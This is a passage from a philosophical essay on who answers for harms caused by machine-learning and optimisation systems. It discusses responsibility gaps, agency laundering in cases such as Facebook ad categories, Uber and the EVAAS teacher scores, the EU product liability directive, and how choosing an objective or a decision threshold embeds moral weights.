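The systems that perform best tend to be the hardest to understand and control. Kiener (2025) accepts that this creates a real difficulty about responsibility, but argues that it leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. If he is right, a victim must decide which of them to turn to. How far the involvement of so many people reduces each person's responsibility is a separate question.

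Other philosophers accept the gap but think it can be tolerable. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that we keep building bridges even though some collapse despite everyone taking reasonable care. They would accept the same for AI, provided that it lowers the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and keeps its failures within a limit as strict as engineers can achieve. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care. Engineers have one for bridges, but lawyers and developers are still arguing about what reasonable care means for a system whose behaviour emerges from training. The objection is fair for now, though it gets weaker as standards for testing AI improve. It also gives practitioners a reason to help write those standards.

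Peter Königs argued in 2022 that philosophers had not explained clearly enough what responsibility gaps are, and that the gaps are no great cause for concern once this is explained. One fear was that people would stop trusting the law if it could not punish anyone for serious harm done by a machine. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) reports Königs's reply that courts can also impose penalties to prevent future harm, and that these may satisfy the public's wish for justice.

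Gogoshin reviews the main theories of blame and finds that it has two basic purposes. It encourages people to behave responsibly, which prevents harm, and it gets people who have done harm to make up for it. Blame is often bad at both, because people who fear it may learn to avoid getting caught, and a wrongdoer with no money or standing may be unable to make amends however sorry he is.

Gogoshin's most concrete evidence comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota. In its early years, the carmaker sacked workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid their mistakes or tried to blame somebody else, and badly made cars left the factory. Toyota later began to welcome reports of problems and to look for causes in the process, and it became known for the quality of its cars. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change. Both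 are success stories chosen by an opponent of blame, and neither separates the effect of ending blame from the effects of other changes. They do suggest that a developer who wants to learn that its software is exhausting drivers should not threaten the practitioner who reports it. But they don't support the idea that nobody need answer for anything, because the new arrangements depended on workers reporting what had gone wrong.

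Danaher makes a bolder claim, that some responsibility gaps are good. He has in mind tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and any decision leaves something to regret. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients, aged 80 and 50, faces such a choice. People cope by persuading themselves that there was a right answer, by passing the decision to someone else, or by deciding and living with it. Passing it on can be cruel to the person who receives it. Danaher mentions content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that the rest of us don't have to. A machine would not suffer in this way, so letting it decide could spare people a heavy burden, but only if we don't then trace the responsibility back to them.

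The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not remove responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers would be responsible for how they divided its budget, he sees no reason why they should escape that responsibility by having a machine divide it. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate may be blameless even when the division of the budget is painful, and that it was never fair to hold anyone fully responsible for a tragic choice.

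Even if Danaher is right about hospitals, his argument does not help someone who builds a system with a narrow objective. He would allow delegation only when we are confident that the system is reliable and takes account of the competing moral considerations. A planner that counts only kilometres ignores the drivers' needs, and driving a little further so that they can have lunch is not a tragic choice.

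### What the practitioner did control

Matthias lists what the designer still decides at each stage of his history of programming. With a neural network, she chooses its structure and what its inputs and outputs mean. With a genetic algorithm, the kind of search in the bicycle cooperative's delivery planner, she at least chooses the symbols that make up a candidate solution. With genetic programming, in which the search produces a whole program, he thinks she no longer chooses even those symbols.

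The list leaves out the objective, although each of these methods needs some way to tell better results from worse ones. In Matthias's example of a genetic algorithm, simulated creatures look for a way through a maze, and those that keep hitting the walls die without offspring. Somebody had to write that rule before the search could begin.

Suppose, for example, that the lift's objective is to minimise average waiting time and that 100 people use it in an hour. Under one pattern of operation, everybody waits 40 seconds, so the average is 40 seconds. Under another, 99 people wait 20 seconds and one person waits half an hour, or 1,800 seconds, so the average is (99 × 20 + 1,800) / 100 = 37.8 seconds. The lift will follow the second pattern because its average is lower.

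Nobody at the manufacturer could have known that this executive would be stranded on this day, but before the lift started learning, anyone there could have worked out that it could lower the average by making one person wait half an hour so that the others saved 20 seconds each. If the practitioner had minimised the average of the squared waiting times instead, the patterns would have scored 1,600 and 32,796, making a 40-second wait for everybody the better result. A simple limit on the longest wait would also have ruled out the second pattern.

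Matthias partly answers this in a footnote, where he says that statistical knowledge, such as knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. A percentage does not identify the next victim, but a person who knows that her policy will harm somebody cannot excuse herself by saying that she did not know whom. Gonçalves and colleagues could not have predicted which runs of their distance-only planner would break a rider's limits, but they could see that it kept happening, and they changed the objective.

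The argument from lost control works much better for harms caused by errors a system makes while learning. A learning lift may strand somebody while trying out a new pattern, even though its objective heavily penalises long waits. Its maker can limit such errors but not prevent them all. One way to tell the two kinds of harm apart is to ask what would happen if the system became better at its task. The lift will strand people less often as it learns, but a planner that saves kilometres by using up drivers' breaks will take more of them as it improves, because that harm comes from what the practitioner asked for.

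Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in rural clinics that have no senior pathologist. Its makers took great care that it would not miss a cancer, but much less care to avoid false alarms, which can cause a healthy person great distress and expense. Matthias thinks the programmer was correct to prefer the less dangerous error and so cannot justly be held responsible for the false alarms. He may well be right that the programmer deserves no blame. But he defends the programmer by giving a good reason for the choice, and people give reasons for choices they controlled. The programmer is therefore answerable for the false alarms, but can justify the choice that led to them.

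The other example is a robot dog that learns to gallop because this makes its battery last longer, and then runs into a small child. "The manufacturer? Why exactly?" Matthias asks. One possible reply is that the manufacturer let a robot used around children change how it moves to improve its performance, but didn't make avoiding collisions with them part of its objective.

This reply is harder to make for some systems. Developers often train chatbots against a second model, which predicts the answers that human raters will like. Nobody wrote down the objective, and a practitioner may be unable to say exactly what it rewards. She still decided to use people's approval as a proxy for good answers, and she or her colleagues chose the raters and their instructions. She therefore still has control over the objective, though it is less direct than if she had written a formula.

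In most cases, then, practitioners meet the control condition for the choice of objective, and a practitioner who set the objective herself cannot excuse that choice by pointing to what the machine learned. She may still not have known what the optimiser would find, and whether that excuses her depends partly on what she could have foreseen.

### Repair without fault

Suppose the practitioner chose a sensible objective and tested the planner carefully, and a driver was hurt in a way no one could have foreseen. She deserves no blame, but she might still owe the driver something.

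In *Moral Luck*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel different from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. A person can have it only about what he himself did, and it often includes a wish to make amends. Other people will rightly try to console the driver by telling him it wasn't his fault. But if he accepted this at once and drove on cheerfully, they would begin to have doubts about him.

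The same doubt applies to a practitioner who hears that her planner has injured someone, checks that she followed procedure and goes back to work. The comparison is not exact, because the lorry driver killed the child directly, while other people's decisions came between the practitioner's work and the injury. Williams was also describing what a decent person feels, and showing that the practitioner owes anybody anything takes a further argument.

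In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. The argument draws on cases of vicarious responsibility, in which a person has to answer for what somebody else did because the two are closely connected, a connection Goetze calls moral entanglement. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, for example, the parents apologise and offer to pay, even though they did not break it themselves. Sparrow used parents to make the opposite point, but he was thinking of children who had left their care. Practitioners who maintain a system and can still change it are more like parents whose children live at home.

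Gogoshin describes a related proposal by Kiener that people who develop or use an AI system should take on answerability for it, which would include explaining what happened, apologising, checking on the injured person and taking precautions against a repeat. Gogoshin also describes Champagne and Tonkens's suggestion that a senior officer could agree in advance to be responsible for whatever a military robot does. This would give victims somebody to turn to, but agreeing to take the blame would not give the officer any more control over the robot.

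Luciano Floridi goes furthest in *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), where he considers harms caused by many small actions, none wrong in itself, across a network of people and programs. He proposes holding everyone whose actions helped cause the harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, unless they can show that they should be exempt. He draws partly on strict liability in law and wants to give everyone in the network a reason to improve how it works. But we would then learn little about a person from being told that they are responsible. The driver who followed the planner's route and the practitioner who wrote its objective would both start out fully responsible, even if the practitioner could have prevented the harm in an afternoon and the driver could not have prevented it at all.

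These proposals are most convincing when applied to explanation and repair. A practitioner can explain what the planner was built to do, look for the cause of the injury and press her employer to correct it, and none of this implies that she is guilty. The proposals are less convincing when applied to compensation, since few individuals could afford to pay it and the law mostly requires companies to do so.

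### Paying for defective software

EU Directive 2024/2853 will make it easier for people in the European Union to make such a claim against a company that sells software. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

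Liability under the directive is strict, so a claimant has to prove only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely.

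The directive also covers products that can keep learning after release, the situation that troubled Matthias. Courts must consider the effect of this ability when they assess a product's safety. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Unpredictability, which Matthias offered as a reason to excuse the manufacturer, is therefore not a defence on its own.

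Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that the defect came from following a legal requirement, or that it probably did not exist when they released the product. They lose the second defence if the defect lies in software, updates or missing safety updates that were still under their control. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. That defence depends on what was knowable, so it does not help a company whose staff never thought of the problem. Member states may remove it under certain conditions, so the same claim could succeed in one country and fail in another.

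This liability does not depend on fault, so it does not settle whether the practitioner deserves blame. The directive makes manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain pay, and an employee who wrote the objective is not one of them.

A practitioner can also deserve blame for harm that her employer does not have to compensate. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the executive who missed his meeting would get nothing. Nor would drivers who lost their breaks but stayed healthy, even if the practitioner knew how her objective would affect them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating responsibility for AI as a problem that new liability rules can solve without any change in how people behave. A developer can insure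 itself against claims, and the insurance will pay whether or not anybody at the company checks how its planner affects the drivers.

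## The view that practitioners answer for what they set a system to pursue

On this view, the practitioner can and must explain why the route planner did not allow for a driver's breaks. An insurer that pays for the driver's injury cannot give that explanation. The practitioner chose distance as the objective, wrote the program that minimises it and delivered it to the courier firm, and she could have acted differently at each step. The program cannot take over her responsibility, because it is not a moral agent.

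Suppose she had instead told a human dispatcher to keep the rounds as short as possible. He could have asked about lunch, left some slack without mentioning it, or refused. If he did none of these things and the drivers suffered, he would share the blame. A program cannot share blame, so people who hold this view think automation leaves more of the responsibility with her, whereas Matthias thought learning machines reduced it.

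### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was one of the first people to warn against leaving one's responsibility to a machine. He did so in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, written in the early 1950s.

Wiener retells "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father uses a magic paw to wish for £200. A man from the factory where his son works then comes to tell the family that the son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. Wiener returned to the story in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) and wrote that magic grants what you ask for, not what you meant or should have asked for. He expected machines to be just as literal. If an army programs a machine to win a war game, the machine will pursue victory even if that wipes out its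 own side, unless somebody has included survival in the definition of victory. The courier firm similarly got the short rounds it asked for.

Wiener thought people were responsible for what they let a machine decide, whether or not it could learn. Anyone who leaves his responsibility to the machine will, he wrote, find it "coming back seated on the whirlwind". He argued that a machine that can't learn follows its instructions literally, so people should examine the principles it works on before they let it decide anything, and that one that can learn might decide differently than they would have.

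Wiener also complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He knew a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano and within a week or two was interested in its mechanism but hardly at all in the music. Wiener thought this attitude was fine in a schoolboy but questioned it in a prominent engineer. He believed that a partial view of human purposes had done little damage in the past only because people lacked the technical means to act on it thoroughly. The delivery rounds likewise left drivers some slack as long as a person had to plan them by hand.

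In the later book Wiener describes a type of engineer or manager, the "gadget worshiper", who likes machines partly because they never talk back. Such a person also wants to avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision, so he places that responsibility on a device that he cannot fully understand but that seems objective. Wiener compares this with shipwrecked sailors drawing lots to decide whom to eat first, and with giving a firing squad some blank cartridges so that each soldier can believe he killed nobody. The two examples differ more than Wiener acknowledges, because the lottery also gives every sailor an equal chance. People can leave a decision to a procedure because it is fair, and Wiener admits that the wish to escape responsibility is hard to prove in any particular case.

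### A committee with a known answer

In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) try to distinguish honest delegation from evasive delegation, which they call agency laundering. They hold a person answerable for an outcome if she had a duty to look out for it, helped to cause it, and had the necessary capacities and information.

In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies, named after a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. She has the authority to do it herself but would rather not face the colleagues who teach the subject. So she gives the decision to a committee and fills it with people she knows will vote for abolition. When the phlogiston scholars complain, she tells them it was the committee's decision.

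Rubel and colleagues draw a definition from this case. A person launders her agency when:

1. she is morally responsible for some domain, such as the curriculum;
2. she ensures that some other person, process or entity, such as the committee, has a causal part in what happens there;
3. she attributes morally relevant qualities to its actions, such as neutrality or reliability, either openly or by implication;
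4. she thereby obscures how far she herself caused what happened; and
5. as a result, she fails to account adequately for events in that domain for which she is morally responsible.

The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with the earnings of a legitimate business. Similarly, the head of department mixes her own decision with a respectable procedure. This deceives her colleagues and, what Rubel et al. think is worse, stops them from demanding reasons from the person who has them. They can ask why she appointed a committee, but they will never learn that she had already decided the result.

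The fifth condition keeps the definition from covering every case of delegation. In a variant of the story, the head knows that any full committee would abolish the subject, but she appoints one because she believes departments should govern themselves. Her colleagues may still overlook her part in the result, but she only has to explain why she left the decision to a committee, and she can do so truthfully. Both heads expect the same vote, so outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart.

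### Advertisers, drivers, teachers and defendants

In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica used Facebook's automated system to buy an advertisement aimed at people in a category called "Jew hater", which had more than 2,200 members. The system reported that the audience was too small and suggested adding other categories, such as "Second Amendment". Facebook approved the advertisement with minor changes. After ProPublica published its findings, Facebook said that algorithms had created the categories from what users typed into their profiles. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, said the company had "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way".

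Rubel and colleagues call this a clear case of agency laundering. Facebook had authority over its platform and already restricted some kinds of advertising, so it was responsible for the domain. It let software create the categories and sold access to them without human review, which implied that they were suitable. It then directed attention to the algorithms and away from its own decision to run them with very little supervision, a decision that saved it labour costs. They don't think it matters whether Facebook knew about the problem or was merely careless, because it laundered whatever degree of agency it had.

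This verdict depends heavily on what Facebook left out. Its statement about the algorithms was true, and any full account would have to include it. The statement was evasive only because Facebook gave it instead of explaining why nobody at the company had looked at the categories.

The ride-hailing company Uber shows that similar software can count as laundering in one case and not in another. Its app reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal and offers them the next passenger before they have dropped off the last. Both features keep people driving longer, and some drivers consider them manipulative. Rubel and colleagues do not count them as laundering, because Uber's part in them is easy to see and a spokesperson described them as ways to encourage driving. They would reconsider if the app influenced drivers so strongly that the drivers' decisions were no longer their own,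 since Uber's influence would then be much greater than it appeared.

They reach the opposite verdict on messages that predict surge pricing, the higher fares that Uber charges when passengers outnumber drivers. Suppose 100 people will want rides on New Year's Eve and 60 drivers plan to work. Uber sends drivers a message predicting a surge, and 40 more turn up, so there is no shortage and fares don't rise. The drivers who came for the extra money earn the ordinary rate. Uber designed the pricing, made the prediction and used it to bring out the drivers who made it false, although Travis Kalanick, a founder of the company, said of surge pricing, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." Uber could have avoided the accusation of laundering by telling drivers that the message itself would make a surge less likely.

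Houston's school district used a system called EVAAS to score teachers from their pupils' test results, and dismissed those with low scores as ineffective. It defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that progress is a poor proxy for good teaching. They cite the American Statistical Association, which said in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores. Teachers could not check their scores, because each score depended on all the others and recalculating them would have been very expensive. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district laundered its responsibility for the dismissals by giving the teachers a reason that was probably false and presenting it as a measurement.

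Their example of how to avoid laundering is a criminal case from Wisconsin. A judge sentencing a man named Loomis referred to his scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The judge also relied on conduct that Loomis had admitted and on how he had behaved under earlier supervision. The state's supreme court accepted this. It ruled that courts must support any use of the scores with independent factors, and must not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports that include the scores to carry warnings about their limits. A Wisconsin judge who uses the scores therefore has to give other reasons for the sentence.

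Rubel and colleagues concede that the judge may have been confabulating, taking his conclusion from COMPAS and finding reasons for it afterwards. His explanation would then have hidden the program's influence. The ruling ensures that somebody answers for each sentence, but not that the answer is sincere.

### How laundering differs from its neighbours

In agency laundering, unlike in a responsibility gap, somebody is responsible and hides it. Rubel and colleagues illustrate the difference with Matthias's example of a robot toy that injures a child. Suppose the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over. The manufacturer is responsible for that decision but has not yet concealed anything. If it then says that nobody can predict how a learning machine will behave, it is using the idea of a responsibility gap to launder its agency. Rubel and colleagues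 do not claim that genuine gaps never occur. A manufacturer that had tested the toy thoroughly might say the same thing and be right, so we need to know what the manufacturer did before the sale to tell the two cases apart.

Bias laundering is a form of agency laundering. Maciej Cegłowski said at a conference in 2016 that machine learning is "like money laundering for bias". A police force that has patrolled Black neighbourhoods too heavily will have recorded more crime there. A program that uses those records to predict crime will direct more patrols to the same places, and because the mathematics is neutral, the result may look neutral too. Agency laundering can also hide wrongs unrelated to bias, and people can use a committee for it as well as a computer.

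Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst use the term masking for the deliberate use of data mining to hide discrimination. A firm that wants to reject women could search for a harmless-looking measure that excludes them. Masking requires an intention to discriminate, but one can find Facebook's explanation inadequate without suspecting the company of that intention.

### "The computer worked it out"

Suppose a driver complains about his lost breaks, and the courier firm's transport manager replies that the computer worked out the best possible round. All five conditions apply. The manager is responsible for the drivers' hours, and he lets the planning software set them. Calling the round "best possible" makes the software's output sound like an impartial finding and obscures the manager's own decision to send the rounds out unchanged. The driver never learns why his breaks did not count.

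The practitioner could give the same sort of answer. If she answers the complaint by saying that the algorithm found the optimal plan, she describes the search but leaves out her choice of what to search for. If she says that she told the program to minimise distance and left out breaks because the firm had not asked for them, she is not laundering her agency. She may still deserve blame for the objective, since people can be honest about a bad decision. Conversely, according to Rubel and colleagues, a company can launder its agency even if it has met its other duties.

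She might also mislead the driver without meaning to. *The Algorithm Decides* (Johnston 2023), an article in an undergraduate philosophy journal, considers people who describe an opaque system as if it were a person, often innocently, to help someone understand a decision. In doing so, they transfer their own agency to something that has none, and the person who wants to challenge the decision loses sight of whom to approach. Rubel and colleagues think their definition of laundering allows for inadvertent cases, but leave open how serious these are. A practitioner can easily avoid the problem by saying "We rank plans by distance and don't count breaks" instead of "the algorithm decided". The driver can follow this explanation just as easily, and can tell from it that there are people to complain to.

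Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who has led AI ethics teams at Accenture and Twitter, calls the habit of blaming technology for people's decisions "moral outsourcing". The podcast *Future Around & Find Out* quotes her as saying that "AI isn't doing anything". She argues that it is people who lay off workers and refuse patients medical cover, and that they should not be able to use AI as a shield. The blog post *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, from Practical Ethics, instead uses the phrase for letting a machine make the moral decision in the first place. Either can happen without the other, since a hospital could let a machine decide and still accept the blame for every result, or make its own decisions and blame the computer when one goes wrong.

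Chowdhury wants people to be able to tell developers that they "built a thing that was broken and flawed". That description fits a program with a bug better than it fits the route planner, which did exactly what the practitioner asked. A developer could truthfully reply that nothing was broken, so the complaint has to be about the objective.

### Who bears the weight of a decision

The case for holding practitioners responsible depends on the premise that a machine cannot take over responsibility from the people who use it. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Susienka defends this premise for life-changing decisions, such as sentencing someone to prison or refusing them treatment. She argues that something is lost when an AI system makes such decisions, even if it always reaches the same answer as a human expert.

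Susienka calls the missing element recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people are owed simply as moral agents. A defendant facing life in prison deserves a judge who understands what the sentence will mean for him, endorses it as her own judgement and tells him so. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. Someone who only reads out a program's result does not bear it, and neither does the program, which has no self-awareness and is not vulnerable in the ways that people are.

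This differs from a responsibility gap, which usually becomes a concern after something has gone wrong. Here the decision may be correct, and everyone knows whose job it was, because judges and doctors already have duties to the people they judge or treat. Susienka thinks that those who outsource such decisions also harm themselves, because they lose the habit of asking whether the rules they apply are good. She wants a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, with the public deciding which. She accepts that someone who has repeatedly faced prejudice from human officials might reasonably prefer a machine.

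A critic could object that her argument is too easy because it assumes that AI systems are not moral agents. She replies that they may pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but that this falls far short of taking responsibility. Even if they could take it, people might still question whether to pass it to something outside their relationships with one another. Her premise is hard to dispute for a program that compares delivery rounds but easier to dispute for systems that can discuss their reasons at length, though discussing reasons does not make a system answerable for them.

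Some of her other claims are weaker. She objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others who resemble them, and says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But doctors also rely on statistics when they recommend a treatment, and their patients would be worse off if they didn't.

Her argument is mainly about the judge and the doctor, and she does not ask a practitioner to take their place. Someone who writes a program for ten thousand patients cannot give each of them the attention that their own doctor owes them. But the practitioner helps decide whether the doctor has a chance to give it. A practitioner who designs the program to send refusals straight to patients removes the person who would have borne the weight of each refusal, and should be able to say why.

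### Does the definition assume what it sets out to show?

Rubel and colleagues' first condition is that the person is already morally responsible for the domain. A sceptic can therefore object that the idea of laundering cannot show that practitioners are responsible. If the practitioner was never responsible for drivers' breaks, she has nothing to launder, and "the algorithm found the shortest plan" is a complete answer to any question about her work.

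The objection is correct that it would be circular to infer that someone is responsible from the claim that she is laundering her agency. Rubel and colleagues avoid this in the case of Facebook by supporting its responsibility with separate facts about its authority and its existing rules. Their definition is useful later, when someone who is responsible uses the machine as an excuse. It also identifies a wrong that would otherwise be easy to miss, since giving a misleading explanation of a bad objective is a separate failing from setting one.

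The practitioner's responsibility therefore has to come from what she did. We can test this by imagining the same conduct without the software. Suppose she sat in the courier firm's office every morning and drew the drivers' shortest rounds on a map, leaving them no time for lunch. The drivers could fairly ask her to explain, and she could not blame the map. She is just as answerable if she writes a program that does the same thing.

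Someone who thinks practitioners owe only skill and honesty could accept this and say that she would have a good answer in both cases, since the firm asked for short rounds and was entitled to judge them. The test cannot settle that dispute. It shows only that any excuse she has comes from the firm's part in the decision, not the machine's.

### Companies and the people who work for them

The agents in these cases are a social network, a ride-hailing company, a school district and a court, and the idea seems to fit organisations like these better than individual engineers. An organisation can tell the public one thing while its staff know another, and it decides how much human supervision to pay for. An engineer may have written one part of a system whose purpose she did not choose, and she may never speak to anyone it affects.

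Rubel and colleagues consider the possibility that no individual developer at Facebook intended to discriminate. They reply that the company's responsibility is spread across its employees, contractors and others, and cannot be reduced to that of any one developer. They add that if only individuals can be responsible, as some philosophers hold, then it is the individuals who have laundered their agency.

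That last step doesn't always follow, because a company can misrepresent a system that its practitioners described accurately. Suppose that a practitioner at the software company warns her manager in writing that the planner will use up drivers' breaks. He ignores her, and a year later the company announces that it never anticipated the problem. The company's explanation is false, but it would be unfair to say that she laundered anything just because she worked there, since she gave an accurate warning in time. Likewise, even if the people who built EVAAS had described accurately what it measured, the Houston school district would still have misled the teachers it dismissed.

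But employees can also shift responsibility onto their organisation, as a company can shift it onto its software. Chowdhury told SiliconANGLE (2019) that people in technology often feel like cogs in a machine that will crush them whatever they do, so each of them passes responsibility on to the whole. Wiener had similarly regarded bureaus, armies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood, and thought it no safer to leave a decision to them than to machines of metal.

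The feeling Chowdhury describes is sometimes accurate. One of forty people tuning a system may have had no say in its objective, in which case she does not deserve blame for it. The practitioner who chose the route planner's objective is in a different position, because she made the choice, even though a colleague could have overruled her. If she tells the drivers that she only worked for the company, she is shifting blame to the company as the transport manager shifts it to the computer.

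## Whether choosing an objective is already a moral judgement

A practitioner can admit that she chose the route planner's objective but deny that the choice was a moral judgement. The courier firm wanted short rounds, distance was easy to measure, and she never formed an opinion about how long a driver should work. Her critics reply that she set how much a driver's time would count when she wrote the formula, even if she never considered it.

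### The price of an hour

Suppose the planner can send a driver on either of two routes. Route A covers 100 km and takes 10 hours. Route B avoids the slow streets in the centre, so it covers 106 km but takes only 9 hours. The practitioner could write an objective that adds a charge for every hour above nine:

score = D + w × (H − 9)

D is the distance in kilometres, H is the length of the day in hours (nine or more), and w is the number of extra kilometres the firm will accept to save the driver an hour. Route A scores 100 + w and route B scores 106. The planner picks the route with the lower score, which is A when w is below 6 and B when w is above 6.

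If she leaves hours out, the score is D, which is the same formula with w set to 0. The planner then picks route A, as it would if she had decided that an hour of the driver's evening was worth 1 km or 5 km.

She might try to avoid putting a value on hours by limiting the planner to routes of nine hours or less. It must then pick B, which is 6 km longer but saves the driver an hour. She never wrote down a value for w, but the planner behaves as if it were above 6. It would pick the shortest route within the limit even if that route were 150 km long, so no saving in distance can justify a tenth hour. Within the limit, time has no weight, and the planner will choose a nine-hour route over a seven-hour one to save 100 metres. Limits have advantages, since anyone can check them and they can't be bargained away, but setting one is still a way of weighing time against distance.

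None of this determines what w should be. A driver paid by the hour may want the longer day. People can also easily adjust weights until they get the answer they want, as Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove warned. The arithmetic shows only that the planner will give the tenth hour some weight, and that leaving hours out of the objective is one way of choosing that weight.

### Pushed to extremes

Giving something zero weight also carries a particular risk, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has stressed. When an objective leaves out some of the things an optimiser can change, the optimiser will often push them to extreme values. If people care about one of those things, the result can be very bad.

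If better software finds a route C, which covers 99.9 km and takes 14 hours, a planner that minimises distance will choose it over route A, and the driver will work four more hours to save the firm 100 metres. No human dispatcher would accept that trade, however much he wanted short routes. A tiny penalty for time would prevent it. Route C scores 99.9 + 5w and route A scores 100 + w, so C wins only if w is below 0.025, or 25 metres per hour. The practitioner may not know whether an hour of a driver's time is worth 2 km or 20, but she can be quite sure that it is worth more than 25 metres.

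Leaving a variable out of the objective doesn't always make it worse. Short routes usually take less time than long ones, so a planner that replaces careless rounds with shorter ones will probably shorten the working day as well. Distance and working time come into conflict later, when the planner is choosing among routes that are all nearly as short as possible. A trial that compares the new rounds with the old ones could therefore find that both distance and hours improved, even though a more thorough search would have made the hours worse.

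Nay (2023) argues in *Law Informs Code* that the function that scores an AI system's actions during training will always capture human values incompletely. A critic therefore can't fault a practitioner merely for leaving something out of an objective, and has to explain why that particular thing belonged there. Nay would look to the law for what is missing, because he thinks it is the most legitimate record of what a society values, even though it partly reflects who has had political power. But working-time law only limits hours, and doesn't set how much weight an objective should give to hours below the limit.

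### Two kinds of mistake

A classifier is a system that sorts cases into groups, such as patients who have a disease and patients who don't. The obvious objective is accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a program that maximises it treats a missed illness as no worse than a false alarm, even though the objective sounds morally neutral.

A short calculation gives the alternative. Suppose a program estimates that a patient has the disease with probability p, and a clinic must decide whether to recall her for tests. Recalling a healthy patient has a cost c_FP (for "false positive") and failing to recall a sick one has a cost c_FN (for "false negative"), while correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of recalling her is (1 − p) × c_FP, and the expected cost of not recalling her is p × c_FN. Recalling her is better if the second is larger,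 which happens when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which maximises accuracy. If a missed case is nine times worse, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

If 100 patients each have a 20% chance of being ill, a clinic that wants accuracy will recall none of them, because it can expect to be right about 80 and wrong about 20. If it thinks a missed case is nine times worse than a false alarm, those 20 mistakes count as 180, against 80 for recalling everybody, so it should recall them all. The patients and the program's estimates are the same in both cases. Matthias's programmer, who preferred false alarms to missed cancers, had already rejected accuracy in favour of giving the two errors different weights.

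The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad one kind of error is taken to be relative to the other. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that estimates people's risk of lung cancer so that doctors can decide whom to screen. It places the threshold for screening at the point where the expected costs, including time off work, worry and complications from needless biopsies, equal the expected benefits. The recommended threshold is a risk of 2%, which on this simple formula means that missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as screening someone who doesn't have one. A doctor who follows the recommendation accepts roughly that ratio, even if she has never seen it.

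Fairness objectives also set such ratios. In the trial data that Coots and colleagues use, 62% of White people were above the 2% threshold, compared with 74% of Black people, 36% of Hispanic people and 35% of Asian people. Some researchers want programs to recommend screening at equal rates across groups. To screen 62% of every group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and raise it to about 2.6% for Black people. By the same formula, a missed cancer would count as about 82 times as bad as a needless scan for an Asian patient but only about 37 times as bad for a Black patient, a difference that hardly anyone who supports equal rates can want.

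Coots and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on outcomes and maximise the total benefit to patients. This is reasonable for their example, but someone still has to decide how many frightening false alarms an extra year of life is worth.

### Health costs in place of health needs

A proxy can make a moral difference even when nobody has consciously traded one harm against another. The best-known case comes from American hospitals. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. These programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to decide which patients to enrol.

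In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used program at a large academic hospital. Their main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The program gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

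Because the researchers also had the patients' medical records, they could compare the health of people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

The developer had trained the program to predict patients' costs as a proxy for how much care they would need. Sick people do cost more, so the proxy looked good by some measures of accuracy. But because access to care is unequal, the United States spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), yet their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). A program could predict these costs perfectly and still underestimate how ill Black patients were.

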